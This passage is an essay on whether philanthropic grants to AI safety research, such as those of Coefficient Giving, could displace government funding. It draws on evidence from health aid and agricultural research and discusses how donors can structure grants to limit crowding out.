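The sizes of these effects can't be applied to AI safety. In health aid alone, estimates of how public money changes with each outside dollar range from a loss of $1.14 to a gain of $1.72. Multiplying Coefficient Giving's grants by any of these estimates would produce a precise but meaningless number.

Philanthropy displaced public money most clearly where governments already had a budget for the same purpose, as with universities and health ministries. Hardly any government had a budget for AI safety research in 2016, but Britain now has one, so philanthropy could displace more public money in future than it did in the field's first decade. The lack of visible displacement so far is therefore only limited reassurance.

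How donors pay also matters more as public budgets grow. Suppose Coefficient Giving offered $20 million directly to a national AI safety institute. If the ministry that funds the institute reacted like the health ministries in the lowest of the main estimates, it would cut its own contribution by about $9 million. A donor could reduce that risk by requiring the ministry to maintain its budget, or by paying for work the institute had no plans to do. Grants to outside researchers carry less of this risk, though the ministry could still decide it no longer needed to fund such researchers itself.

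Donors should also not assume that they can undo crowding out by leaving. Ministries may have moved the money to other programmes, which will have defenders. A gradual handover like the one in agricultural research, with public funders agreeing to take over particular institutes, is safer than a sudden exit meant to force a government to act.

These fields offer much less guidance about AI companies. The health study covered governments, the field experiments covered households, and the tax returns came from nonprofits, so none of them shows how a company changes its own research when a foundation pays for similar work.
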